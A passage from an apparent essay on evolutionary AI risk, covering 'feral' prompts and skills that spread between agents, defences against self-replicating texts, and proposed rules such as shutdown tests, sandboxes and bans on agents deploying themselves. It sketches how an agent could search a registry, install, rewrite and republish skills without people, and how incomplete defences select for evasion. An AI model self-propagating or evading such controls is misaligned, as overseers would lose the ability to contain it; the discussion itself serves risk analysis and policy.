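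An artifact can be harmful without being selfish. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state this position in the title of a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list the article among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution, so the disagreement with Hendrycks is about the source of the danger, not whether it exists. The token market illustrates harm without selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues compare its cheap, useless agents to the selfish ones Hendrycks describes, but no agent in the market was pursuing an interest of its own.

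This separation is useful for small files because we can ask whether copying favours a trait that hurts people without the strained claim that a prompt is selfish. It also weakens the reassurance that Boudry and Friederich draw from domestication. Even if they are right that human selection won't produce power-hungry systems, they would still need to show that it avoids harmful side effects.

### What a feral prompt would be

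A small file would go feral if it spread from agent to agent with nobody choosing it. This nearly happened on the German wikis, where people neither set criteria for the agents' notes nor controlled the copying, which meets the definition of an ecosystem scenario. Boudry's claim that today's AI systems have lived under "total domestication" is therefore a little too strong if it covers the text that agents write. But nothing on the wikis appears to have evolved in a dangerous direction, because the words spread mostly by drift.

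Müller and his co-authors asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, and that no AI system has such a history. A commenter on his first essay similarly distinguished feral animals from wild ones. Feral dogs descend from domestic dogs and keep many traits that people bred into them, such as readily wagging their tails, whereas wolves never had human breeders.

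A feral prompt would also depend on its domesticated past because it would need a base model to run on. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the contagious texts that researchers had evolved, and a developer can put such a warning into every copy of a hosted model. This is a strong defence, and farmers have nothing like it against weeds. It is much weaker for open models, since people can keep running old versions that lack the warning.

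Incomplete defences also select for whatever evades them. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotic resistance, and Boudry agrees that autonomous AI systems would be hard to eradicate once loose.

Boudry expects an arms race, not a catastrophe. Some computer viruses already rewrite their own code to avoid detection, and defenders have kept up for decades. He also notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, though he admits that human hunters drove several large mammals to extinction. The computer virus comparison seems more useful for skills and prompts, because defenders must also recognise a harmful file after somebody has changed it.

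### Checking for an evolutionary loop

Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for a regulator. They propose assessing whether an agent, together with the software around it, contains a working evolutionary loop. Their example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The assessment covers five properties, which the table applies to skills on public registries.

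| Property to assess | Skills on public registries |
|---|---|
| Creating copies or new instances autonomously | Mostly absent, since people publish and install them |
| Persistence of heritable material | Present, since an install copies the whole folder |
| Mechanisms for variation | Present, since people and models can rewrite the text |
| Selection pressures | Present in rankings and installs, but with an unclear link to quality |
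| Access to the outside world | Common, since over half show signs of running commands or using the network |

Skills therefore have most of the parts of a Darwinian process, but people still complete the cycle. It would take little for an agent to replace them. The agent would only have to search a registry, install a skill, rewrite it after a failure and publish the new version. An assessment of the agent alone, before anyone connected it to the registry, could easily miss this possibility.

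Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges and settings. Records on ClawHub and Hugging Face fall well short of that. Better records would let researchers measure heredity and count descendants for public artifacts, the main things missing from the evidence so far. A hidden marker like the one in Li and colleagues' search table could help when somebody omits the source.

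The proposed release rules are stricter. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require sandboxes, independent logs of risky tool use and shutdown tests. Developers would also have to sign each variant of an agent so that they could revoke it. Rana and Singh call these rules thresholds but don't specify how much variation or selection would be too much.

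The rules also apply only to developers of high-impact systems, which most people who write skills and prompts are not. A registry could sign its skills and withdraw one that proved harmful, which would stop new installs and perhaps disable existing ones, but it could not revoke a version that a user had reworded and saved under another name.
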